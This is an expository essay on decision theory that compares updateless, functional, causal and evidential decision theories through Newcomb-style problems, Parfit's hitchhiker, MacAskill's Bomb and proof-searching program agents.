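EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a possible history of the world, and U(E) is its value. M(f, E) is the probability that E would happen if the agent's program implemented f. Before taking any observation into account, the agent finds the policy with the highest sum of M(f, E)U(E) over all possible histories. It then takes the action that policy assigns to what it observes.

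In the standard Newcomb's problem the agent learns nothing about box B before choosing, so only two policies matter. They are worth $990,000 and $11,000, as before. The effect of ignoring observations is clearer in a case called counterfactual mugging, which Dai works through. An agent has $100. A predictor tosses a fair coin, and if it lands heads she asks for the $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. With a perfect predictor, the two policies are worth:

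Pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse on heads: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

A UDT agent pays even after seeing heads, when paying can no longer gain it anything. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents would refuse at that point, although they would have agreed to the policy beforehand.

UDT and timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, recommend different acts in this case. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* already represents the agent as a computation that may be running in several places, and it recommends one-boxing. But a timeless agent updates on what she sees before choosing an act, so she keeps her $100 once the coin has landed heads.

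FDT is much closer to UDT. FDT's formula does not condition on observations, so an FDT agent would pay. The formula given earlier selects a single act for the observation x, but Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that compares policies. The remaining differences are mostly in representation. FDT uses a dependency graph, while UDT uses programs and what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" to estimate how they would run. Neither theory explains where these estimates should come from.

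### The forerunners

UDT combines choosing policies instead of acts with treating the choice as the logical output of an algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein discuss these ideas separately, and each has other sources.

The philosopher David Gauthier argued from the late 1980s that agents facing Newcomb-like problems should evaluate whole plans, not individual decisions. Gary Drescher proposed a policy-based theory in 2006 that was closer to EDT than to CDT. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gave an exact rule for doing what one would have bound oneself to do:

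CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

CS is a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The sum runs over possible worlds w, and ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and values. Critics asked why anyone should act on her initial beliefs when she has better ones now. Meacham replied that the act a strategy selects does depend on her present beliefs, and that demanding more assumes the standard theory. The other idea is that an agent should consider changes in the logical output of her decision algorithm, not just in her physical act. Soares and Fallenstein credit Wolfgang Spohn and Yudkowsky with discovering this independently. Dai combined it with the choice of a policy.

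In the standard Newcomb's problem, UDT recommends one-boxing because the forecast depends logically on what the agent's algorithm outputs, regardless of when the predictor made it. Meacham's rule has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how one reads ic(w : CS). If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, no strategy the agent adopts can have caused it, so the causal version still recommends two-boxing.

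### An offer that loses money

Two-boxers can say that they lose nothing in Newcomb's problem, since they leave with $1,000 and the million was never available to them. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case where this defence fails.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer has no way to randomise. Whichever box he buys, it contains the $3 only if she was wrong, so on average he makes:

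0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

He would do better to walk away. But suppose he follows CDT. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she expected him to buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. He reasons that yesterday's prediction is beyond his influence:

P(money in first box) = p₂ + p₀

P(money in second box) = p₁ + p₀

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, the two boxes' probabilities of containing the money add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of these probabilities must then be 0.5 or more, so he calculates that buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. He buys it and immediately thinks it is probably empty.

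Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers. CDT's defenders usually attribute a change of plan in Newcomb's problem to the agent's loss of causal control over box B when the predictor examines her. The buyer loses no such control between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already made her prediction.

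The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, even though a causal decision theorist might object that nobody could predict her well enough. If the seller is right 51% of the time, she can still profit by putting an amount between $2.00 and $2.04 in the boxes. People are at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A buyer might escape the original offer by tossing a coin, but the seller can change the terms so that she empties both boxes if she sees him toss it.

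The offer is strong evidence against orthodox CDT, because the buyer can decline without paying anything and anyone who can predict him has a reason to exploit him. An FDT agent refuses because she values the output "buy" at −$0.25 for either box and "buy neither" at $0. An EDT agent also refuses, for the same reason that she one-boxes, and on Oesterheld and Conitzer's reading, followers of Gauthier's and Spohn's theories refuse too. An argument for FDT over EDT therefore needs a case where the two differ, such as the researcher's message about the scandal.

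Refusing the offer also doesn't commit anyone to one-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version of CDT in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under one of these distributions, so he buys neither, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells could presumably refuse too, since their argument for two-boxing applies only when the agent still knows which option is best after deciding to take it.

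Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better. In one of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, the man would probably never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a much better life. However, Schwarz compares only people who have already been born, and a defender of FDT could object that this leaves out the sons that CDT agents never have.

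## When the agent sees the million before choosing

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes. Suppose she sees $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B. She then knows that she will leave with $1,000,000 if she takes only box B and $1,001,000 if she takes both. She should take both boxes according to CDT and EDT, but only box B according to FDT and UDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Drescher. Gibbard and Harper had already described a closely related problem, as Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories*, in which the agent takes the contents of box B, finds out what she has, and then decides whether to take the $1,000 as well. Older works can be confusing because Parfit, Gauthier and Broome use "transparency" to mean that others can predict the agent, not that she can see into the boxes.

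### Why the prediction has to be conditional

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the same condition. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* uses a simpler rule, in which the million is there if the predictor expects the agent to one-box. That rule works for closed boxes but causes problems once the agent can see what the predictor did.

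An agent who always does the opposite of what the predictor expected takes both boxes if she sees the million. If she sees an empty box, she takes only that one and leaves with nothing. Under the simple rule, no predictor, however good, can get her choice right. If an agent instead always does what was predicted, either prediction would come true, so the rule doesn't settle whether her box should be full or empty.

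The conditional rule avoids both problems, because the predictor only has to work out what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The contrary agent would take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the million out. The agent then sees an empty box and takes only that one, but this doesn't make the prediction wrong, because it covered only what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

Nobody can check the prediction when box B is empty. The agent may say that she would have left the $1,000 if she had seen the million, but she can't prove it because she never faced that choice.

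The question is also clearer if the predictor is slightly fallible. If the predictor were perfect, anyone who saw a full box would be certain to one-box, and it would be unclear what it means to ask whether they should take both. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, any agent might see a full box or an empty one.

### The four policies

Eckhardt (2013), in *The Open Box Game*, notes that there are four possible strategies, since the agent can take one box or two on seeing box B full, and one or two on seeing it empty. If the predictor is right about 99% of agents of every kind, the strategies are worth:

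| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take only B | Take only B | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only B | $10,010 |

An agent with the best policy sees the million 99 times in 100 and takes only that. The other time, the predictor has misjudged her and she picks up the $1,000:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

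An agent who always takes both boxes usually finds box B empty:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT and EDT start from what the agent has seen instead of comparing these policies. If box B is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it is empty, they are worth $0 and $1,000. Once an EDT agent has looked, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, just as it wouldn't be after a signal from a friend who never misreads the box. Followers of either theory therefore take both boxes whatever they see, and 99 in 100 of them see an empty box. Greene observes that one can now ask evidential decision theorists "why ain'cha rich?" too.

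A UDT agent compares the policies as if she had not yet looked, finds that the first is best, and follows it. An FDT agent gets there by considering what her decision function outputs when the input is "box B is full". Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate:

Value of "one-box on full" = $990,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000

Value of "two-box on full" = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000

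One-boxing does much better than two-boxing for any q. The agent reasons that if her function made her take both boxes on seeing the million, the predictor would probably have foreseen this, and she would probably be looking at an empty box. She gives weight to this possibility even though she can see that it isn't the case. If box B is empty, she takes both boxes, because whether the predictor fills the box doesn't depend on what she would do on seeing it empty.

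A critic will say that the agent should revise her plan once she knows the million is there. Eckhardt replies that it is reasonable to revise a strategy given new information, but that seeing the boxes tells the agent nothing she had not already considered when forming the strategy. The plan always included an instruction for a full box, and she has now learned that it applies. A causal decision theorist can accept that the plan covered this situation and still think the instruction is a bad one to follow now.

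Topper points out that an FDT agent does better with transparent boxes than with closed ones. She gains only $10 on average, because one time in 100 she sees that the million is missing and takes the $1,000. But an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as an argument for one-boxing, because they think a rational agent should never expect information to make her worse off. It is a better argument against EDT than against CDT, because a CDT agent would pay nothing to avoid looking.

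### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people who find one-boxing absurd here would do much the same in a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is safely in the city, should she pay?

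A CDT or EDT agent would not pay after being rescued, because by then paying would only cost her $1,000. If she knows this about herself, she cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her to die. An FDT agent would pay and can honestly promise to, so she will probably get the ride.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the transparent Newcomb problem with different scenery. The ride corresponds to the million in box B, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving box A. If we value survival at $1,000,000, then:

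Value of being someone who would pay = 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010

Value of being someone who would refuse = 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

These values are $1,000 lower than those of the best policy and of always taking both boxes, respectively, because the hitchhiker already owns the $1,000 that Newcomb's agent finds in box A. She has only two policies because she has nobody to pay if the driver leaves her in the desert.

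Yudkowsky and Soares suggest two reasons why people might judge the cases differently. The boxes story vividly evokes the money left behind, while the desert story evokes death. The hitchhiker who refuses to pay also betrays someone who saved her life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing don't deserve much trust.

The moral difference may matter more than they allow. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes a version without it. Everyone in the world is in a deep sleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time wakes only the people it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later. Waking up is very good for them, but cutting off the leg benefits no one and keeps no promise. The structure is the same as the hitchhiker's, and FDT recommends cutting off the leg, but its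 recommendation seems much harder to accept here than in the hitchhiker's case.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that we could also get agents to cooperate in such cases by changing what they care about. If the hitchhiker would feel worse about cheating her rescuer than about losing $1,000, then under CDT she should pay, and she can honestly promise to do so. This explains why decent people pay the driver, but it gives them no reason to leave $1,000 in a box. Schwarz is content with that because problems like Newcomb's almost never arise in our world.

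### Committing before looking

All sides agree that an agent who hears about the transparent problem before the prediction should commit herself to one-boxing if she can. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should one-box even if she never made that commitment, because if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to act as though one had.

An EDT agent has a reason to commit herself even after the predictor has left, if she has not yet looked. Suppose her eyes are shut and someone offers to hold a deposit of $1,001, which she will lose if she takes both boxes when box B is full. If she accepts and then sees the million, taking both would leave her with $999,999, so she takes only box B. If she sees an empty box, she takes the $1,000 and gets her deposit back. She therefore follows the best policy, and on EDT accepting the offer is worth $990,010. Without the deposit,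 she would take both boxes whatever she saw, which is worth $11,000.

A CDT agent would turn down the same offer, as she would any commitment to one-box once the predictor has left.

EDT with precommitment can therefore match UDT, but only if the agent understands the problem before she sees the boxes, has some way of binding herself, and realises that she would otherwise take both. If she assumes that she could one-box when the time came, she will see no point in the deposit. And if she sees a full box without any warning, EDT recommends two-boxing.

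Greene makes a similar criticism of the philosopher Edward McClennen, whose "resolute" agents stick to the plans they have made. An agent with no warning of the prediction has not made a plan, so she takes both boxes. Meacham's rule requires only a hypothetical commitment. On its evidential reading, it gives the same answer as UDT in the transparent problem, even for an agent who had no warning. But Greene rejects this reading because it also implies that people should not smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

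Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, doubts that commitment can show one-boxing to be rational. Many one-boxers in an undergraduate class Schwarz taught did not follow EDT. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million will be there, and they agreed that this applies to transparent boxes too. Schwarz accepts that an ideally rational agent might bind herself in advance, but argues that she would then carry out the plan like an automaton, without ever having made a rational decision to one-box.

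### Do one-boxers really do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers end up richer, since FDT agents nearly always see a full box and CDT agents nearly always see an empty one. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that among agents who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among agents who see an empty box. FDT does better only if we also count its effect on which of these situations its followers are likely to face.

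Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its lifetime should count this effect. But even the engineer would have to know what problems the agent was going to meet. Schwarz illustrates this with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. Box B is closed again, and a demon has worked out what the agent would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The demon leaves box B empty if she would one-box there and puts in a million if she would two-box. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since doing so has no bearing on what the demon found. If the demon and the original predictor are both right 99% of the time, the expected winnings are:

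| | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who one-boxes in Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Agent who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $991,000 |

An agent equally likely to face either problem averages $501,000 as a two-boxer and $500,500 as a one-boxer. Schwarz thinks neither problem is more far-fetched than the other, so we can't say which disposition is more profitable without knowing more about the world.

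A reader of Schwarz's post objected that people often decide whether to trust someone by judging her character, whereas demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare. That seems right, and is a good reason to be trustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so they may not need FDT to behave well.

Newcomb's Revenge is an objection to the view that an agent should one-box whatever else she might face. It is a weaker objection to UDT, which evaluates a policy across all the situations the agent might be in. Under UDT, she should two-box in the original problem if she thinks it and Newcomb's Revenge are equally likely. Defenders of FDT might call the case unfair, because the agent's winnings depend on what she would do in a different problem. But when box B is empty in the transparent problem, her winnings also depend on what she would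 have done in a situation she isn't in. These defenders would have to explain why changing what she sees leaves the problem the same but changing the game does not.

### Greene's test of decision theories

Greene tries to make the appeal to results more rigorous by treating a decision theorist like a scientist testing a drug. An experiment needs an independent variable, the thing the experimenter changes, and Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what that variable should be.

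One possible experiment tests acts by holding the contents of the boxes fixed and comparing taking one with taking both. Two-boxing then yields $1,000 more, whether or not the boxes are transparent. Another tests decision theories by giving different theories to different groups of agents, letting the predictor examine them all, and comparing how much money each group takes home. In the second experiment, a theory that recommends leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box wins easily. EDT's followers do well with closed boxes and badly with transparent ones, so Greene thinks their wealth in the standard problem does not vindicate the theory.

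Greene favours testing theories. Bad luck, false beliefs and lack of ability can all keep an agent from her goals, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. A causal decision theorist can reply that any sensible way of choosing will keep an agent from her goals if somebody sets out to reward those who choose differently.

To exclude rigged cases, Greene requires a fair test to have agents with accurate beliefs and unlimited power to calculate, and rewards that make no reference to the theory the agents follow. A demon who kills everyone who uses CDT violates the last condition, just as a drug trial would be worthless if someone poisoned all the patients who received the drug. Newcomb's predictor meets the condition because she responds only to predicted behaviour.

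But the demon in Newcomb's Revenge seems to pass for the same reason. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair test. If so, we can rank theories by their success only relative to a chosen set of problems, and a two-boxer and a one-boxer would probably choose different sets.

Greene's method is also limited when the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, because the agent's theory cannot have had any causal effect on the forecast. Greene says that an experiment on such a case measures the success of whatever produced the agent, not of the agent's own way of deciding. FDT still recommends one-boxing in such cases.

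Yudkowsky and Soares also illustrate the point about success by saying they think anyone would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, answers in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that this depends on what the parent knows. If the parent had already seen into the boxes and the daughter had not, the parent would hope that she followed CDT. This parent is in the same position as the informed friend, while a parent who had not looked would rather have a daughter who one-boxes.

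### MacAskill's Bomb

An FDT agent who sees a full box and leaves the extra $1,000 still gets $1,000,000. Suppose instead that the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to one-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is then to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. This policy earns 0.99 × $1,001,000, or $990,990, on average, while always taking both boxes still earns $11,000. But one in 100 agents who follow the best policy will see an empty box, leave the $1,000 and get nothing.

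MacAskill's case, called Bomb, has the same structure but a much worse outcome. The agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if she takes that box. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to choose the right-hand box, and would have left it out if she had expected the agent to choose the left-hand one. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

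CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100, while FDT recommends taking the left-hand box with the bomb in it. If her decision function outputs "left", the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and put no bomb in the box, so she saves $100. Judged in advance, a policy of choosing the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of a horrible death, while choosing the right-hand box on seeing the bomb costs $100 almost every time. The left-hand policy is better unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

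MacAskill thinks this recommendation is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends in their own hard cases. FDT conflicts with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. He adds that a similar principle could be stated for near-certainty, in case someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain of anything.

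This principle already rules out one-boxing when the agent can see the million, so anyone who accepts FDT's answer in that case must reject the principle. But Bomb shows how much an agent may have to give up by rejecting it.

The recommendation also depends on exactly what was predicted. MacAskill says that the predictor ran a simulation of the agent, but not whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Wei Dai points out that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, UDT recommends paying the $100. The prediction was then only about what the agent would do without a bomb in front of her, so she can take the left-hand box when she sees no bomb and still avoid it when she sees one. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) specifies that the prediction was about what she would do on seeing the bomb. In that version, FDT does recommend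 taking the left-hand box.

Our intuitions may also be responding to a possibility that the story rules out, which is that someone has misled the agent about the predictor. A real person who was sure that she would take the left-hand box, and then saw a bomb in it, should conclude that this had happened, because almost any other explanation would be more likely than a one in a trillion trillion error. That would be an excellent reason to pay the $100, and it is hard to ignore completely when imagining the case. Even so, taking the bomb seems wrong to many people who understand that the story excludes this explanation.

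### Judging the policy

Defenders of FDT and UDT reply that we should judge the agent's policy by the probabilities that held before she looked. Abram Demski, who defends UDT in the comments on MacAskill's critique, compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. The bet was good even though she lost it. Demski adds that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it. In Bomb, that account implies that agents who would take the left-hand box almost never see a bomb there.

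The comparison is imperfect because a gambler who has lost has no decision left to make, while the agent in Bomb can still save her life for $100. She is more like a losing gambler who could leave without paying and is certain that nobody will ever try to collect the debt.

MacAskill raises a different objection to judging choices by earlier probabilities. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities, avocado is the better choice, yet you should obviously have the hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by your earlier probabilities was to eat whichever sandwich you turned out to like, which tells you to choose hummus. In ordinary life, following the best policy and acting on your latest information lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when what you would do in one situation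 affects which situation you are likely to be in, as it does when someone is predicting you.

People sometimes endorse policies like this, such as refusing to pay ransoms. Suppose a criminal is deciding whether to encrypt a company's files. He makes money if the company pays, but otherwise he has wasted his effort and risked police attention. He therefore attacks only companies that he expects to pay, so a company that would always refuse is almost never attacked. Very occasionally he misjudges one, and it loses files it could have bought back cheaply. The policy that leads to this loss protects the company the rest of the time. Bomb has the same structure if we give the predictor a similar reason to leave people alone when she expects them to choose the left-hand box.

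The comparison makes FDT's answer less bizarre, since game theorists have long discussed whether to carry out a threat or keep a commitment when doing so no longer benefits the agent. But most of us also think a company should refuse to pay because paying would invite the next attack. That reason doesn't apply in Bomb, where the predictor is dead and nobody else is left.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a blackmail case in which you are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again. You can keep a ruinous secret from coming out by paying $1, and the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. According to functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay, because you can no longer avoid the blackmail. But he admits that neither side can prove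 its judgement from premises that the other would accept.

### What the dispute turns on

One-boxers and two-boxers agree about nearly all the consequences. Agents who would leave the $1,000 usually find a million, and an agent already looking at the million gets more by taking both boxes. The two sides disagree about whether she should choose by comparing the outcomes still open to her or by following the policy that was best before she looked.

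MacAskill suggests that we can evaluate acts, dispositions and characters alike by asking which would have the best effects, a view he calls global CDT. It can then be right to be disposed to pay the driver, even though paying is the wrong act. He thinks FDT's defenders are asking which decision procedure an agent should adopt, whereas CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right. Demski objects that the best procedure should recommend the best acts, and he considers it a flaw in CDT and EDT that they would often recommend that an agent replace them.

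The essay on "commitment theory" goes further towards a compromise by proposing that everyone commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Someone who managed this would behave like an FDT agent, and would even take the bomb, but she would not have to believe that her act was rational when she performed it. A causal decision theorist could accept much of this, since she already approves of binding herself before a prediction is made.

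But the disagreement is still substantive. Suppose someone shows two full boxes to a woman who has never heard of Newcomb's problem or made any such commitment, explains the rules and asks her to choose. According to CDT, EDT and global CDT, she should take both, and a commitment she never made gives her no reason to do otherwise. According to FDT and UDT, she should leave the $1,000. Their defenders have to persuade her that she should give it up for a policy whose benefit she can already see and will keep either way.

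## When the agent is a program whose code can be read

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem is a computer program that you write and hand in. The predictor then needs only some skill as a programmer. She reads the source code, works out what the program will do, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if it will one-box. Then she runs the program, and you keep the money in the boxes it takes.

Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes the whole game as a short program. In the version below, A is the submitted program, which returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing, and U is the world around it:

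```
def U():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the predictor fills box B
    if A() == 1:
        return box_b                      # A takes only box B
    else:
        return box_a + box_b              # A takes both boxes
```

U returns $1,000,000 if A is `return 1` and $1,000 if A is `return 2`. No submission earns $1,001,000, because U uses the same output to fill the box and to determine the payout. Writing a program that prints "I will one-box" when asked and then takes both boxes wouldn't help, because the predictor would also read the code that takes both boxes. If she misread one program in 100, one-boxing programs would average $990,000 and two-boxing programs $11,000.

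The best program may take both boxes in some games. Suppose it plays many games, and in some of them the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to fill box B, instead of reading the code. An input tells the program which method she used in each game. One-boxers and two-boxers would then submit the same program, which one-boxes when she has read the code and two-boxes when she has tossed the coin. Two-boxing in the coin games earns it $501,000 on average instead of $500,000.

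### Choice machines

Gary Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) uses a simulated, deterministic world to explain why it makes sense to ask what a program should do even when its code already settles what it will do. A creature in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. Its program works out that moving right would bring the fruit and moving left would mean a fall, compares these outcomes, and moves right. The creature was always going to move right, but it did so because of the comparison. A creature that skipped the comparison because the future was already fixed would do worse.

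Drescher concludes that choosing is a kind of computation. Like adding up a list of numbers, it is a real process even though only one result is possible. A choice machine has to consider several actions, work out what would happen if it took each one, and act on the result. The program `return 1` doesn't choose anything, because it does not compare actions before returning its answer.

Drescher then argues that we can have a choice about things we do not cause. In Drescher's example, the universe has property P at a given moment if the laws of physics, applied to its complete state at that moment, imply that Drescher's right hand will be up exactly a billion years later. If Drescher wants the universe to have had P a billion years ago, raising the hand now guarantees that it did. This doesn't change the past or cause anything in it, but Drescher claims to have as much choice about P as about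 the hand. Newcomb's predictor takes a snapshot of the universe and calculates from it what the agent will do, so on this view the agent also has a choice about what the snapshot contained.

A causal decision theorist can reject the argument at the first step. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Drescher had raised a hand that in fact stayed down, a tiny violation of the laws of nature would have occurred shortly before the hand went up. The distant past would have been the same, so P would still have been false. Drescher doubts that choices should be based on this kind of conditional, but admits he has no full theory to replace it.

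Lewis's account is harder to apply to a program. If `return 1` returned 2 while everything earlier stayed the same, the computer would have malfunctioned. Box B would then be full and the machine would collect $1,001,000, but a payoff that depends on faulty hardware doesn't help us decide which program to write.

### Advice to the programmer

Two-boxers reply that submitting a one-boxing program is like promising to one-box before the prediction, which CDT already recommends. They say this is advice for the programmer, who can still affect the contents of box B, and not for the program, which can't.

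They can support this by changing when the programmer acts. Suppose you can edit the program after the predictor has filled box B but before the program runs, and she did not foresee this. You should obviously make the program take both boxes, which will earn you $1,001,000. One-boxers agree, because she predicted the program and not you. Soares and Fallenstein, who argue against CDT, accept the same point about two copies of a program that are about to play against each other. If you can rewrite one copy after the copying, they agree with CDT that you should make it exploit the other.

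The one-boxer answers that the program never gets an opportunity like this. Any routine for reconsidering at the last moment is part of the code, which the predictor has read. She has already worked out what the program will conclude when it runs, so if it will conclude that it should take both boxes, she has left box B empty.

This matters most when the submission is a choice machine and the programmer has to decide how it should compare its options. If she installs CDT, the machine will two-box and earn $1,000, so a programmer who follows CDT will install something else. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with higher stakes. A researcher who has read a trading agent's code can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays her $100 million. She would also lose $150 million if the virus went off, so she releases it only if she is sure the agent will pay.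 A designer who follows CDT will build an agent that refuses to pay, but an agent that follows CDT will pay if the virus is already out.

This is consistent, because the designer can influence the researcher but the agent cannot. Still, it means that a competent designer would not build CDT into any machine whose code others can read.

Another response is to deny that the program decides anything when it runs. On this view, an agent makes a decision only while its later actions are still open, and afterwards it only carries out that decision. The programmer decided when she wrote the code. If a perfect predictor has scanned a human being, the human decided when she last thought about this sort of problem before the scan. One-boxers and two-boxers then have nothing left to dispute, because they agree about what to decide before the scan, and advice is pointless afterwards, when the agent can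 no longer do otherwise.

The proposal explains some cases well. Suppose the predictor has scanned you but not your two friends, and didn't account for their influence on you. You then promise to do whatever they tell you. Both friends should tell you to take both boxes, even though one of them is a committed one-boxer, because the predictor hasn't predicted their decision.

But if an action that earlier events have settled is not a decision, then nobody in a deterministic world ever decides anything, including the programmer. Drescher's creature would not be choosing the fruit. It is also strange to credit the decision to a programmer who wrote a general-purpose choice machine and had never heard of Newcomb's problem, since the machine first compares one-boxing with two-boxing when it runs. And if the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the scan may leave the action open, in which case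 the original dispute returns.

### Agents that search for proofs

A choice machine has to work out what would happen if it returned 1 and if it returned 2. Slepnev proposed that it do this by proving theorems. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) describes the basic design. The agent has the source code of A and of U. It searches for proofs, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), of sentences of the form "if A returns a, then U returns u". Once it has proved one for each action, it returns the action with the highest u.

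For the program U above, the proofs are short. If A returns 1, then `box_b` is 1000000 and U returns `box_b`, so U returns $1,000,000. If A returns 2, then `box_b` is 0 and U returns the sum of the boxes, which is $1,000. Neither proof depends on how A works. No one has to give the agent a graph showing that the prediction depends on its output, as they would for an FDT agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a major advantage, because the proof has to account for every place in the world where the agent's code makes a difference.

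Other, misleading proofs may also exist. In logic, a conditional with a false "if" part is true. If A returns 2, then "if A returns 1, then U returns $0" is true, and so is "if A returns 1, then U returns a billion dollars". An agent that proved the first statement early in its search might two-box because of it, which would make the statement true.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show that this can really happen, using an agent that may take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff and taking the $10 leads to another. If it finds a proof in which the $5 does better, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0." Then:

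1. Suppose there is a proof of P. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. Both halves of P are then true. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5, and it does not take the $10, so the second conditional has a false "if" part.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this, because steps 1 and 2 use only the agent's code.
4. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can prove P.
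5. So there is a proof of P, and the agent takes the $5.

Further thought would not help this agent, because its reasoning contains no mistake. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the $5 the action that follows a successful search. But even if the agent compared the two actions evenly, its choice would still depend on which proofs it found first. Conditional probabilities don't solve the problem either, because if the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the expected value of taking it is 0/0.

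Slepnev avoids these proofs with a rule that Vladimir Nesov had suggested, called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether its axioms prove that it will not take some action. If they do, it immediately takes that action. Suppose the axioms proved both "if A returns 1, then U returns $0" and the correct "if A returns 1, then U returns $1,000,000". Together they would imply that A does not return 1. The rule would then make A return 1, so the axioms would have proved something false. If the axioms prove only truths, then, the misleading proof does not exist. The agent finds the two correct conditionals and one-boxes.

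The rule never has to take effect, because its presence in the code is enough to make it impossible to prove from the axioms which action the agent will take. The agent can then treat both actions as possible. But the argument assumes that the agent can always tell whether a proof exists, so Slepnev gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any program will ever stop. A real program would have to stop searching for a proof at some arbitrary point.

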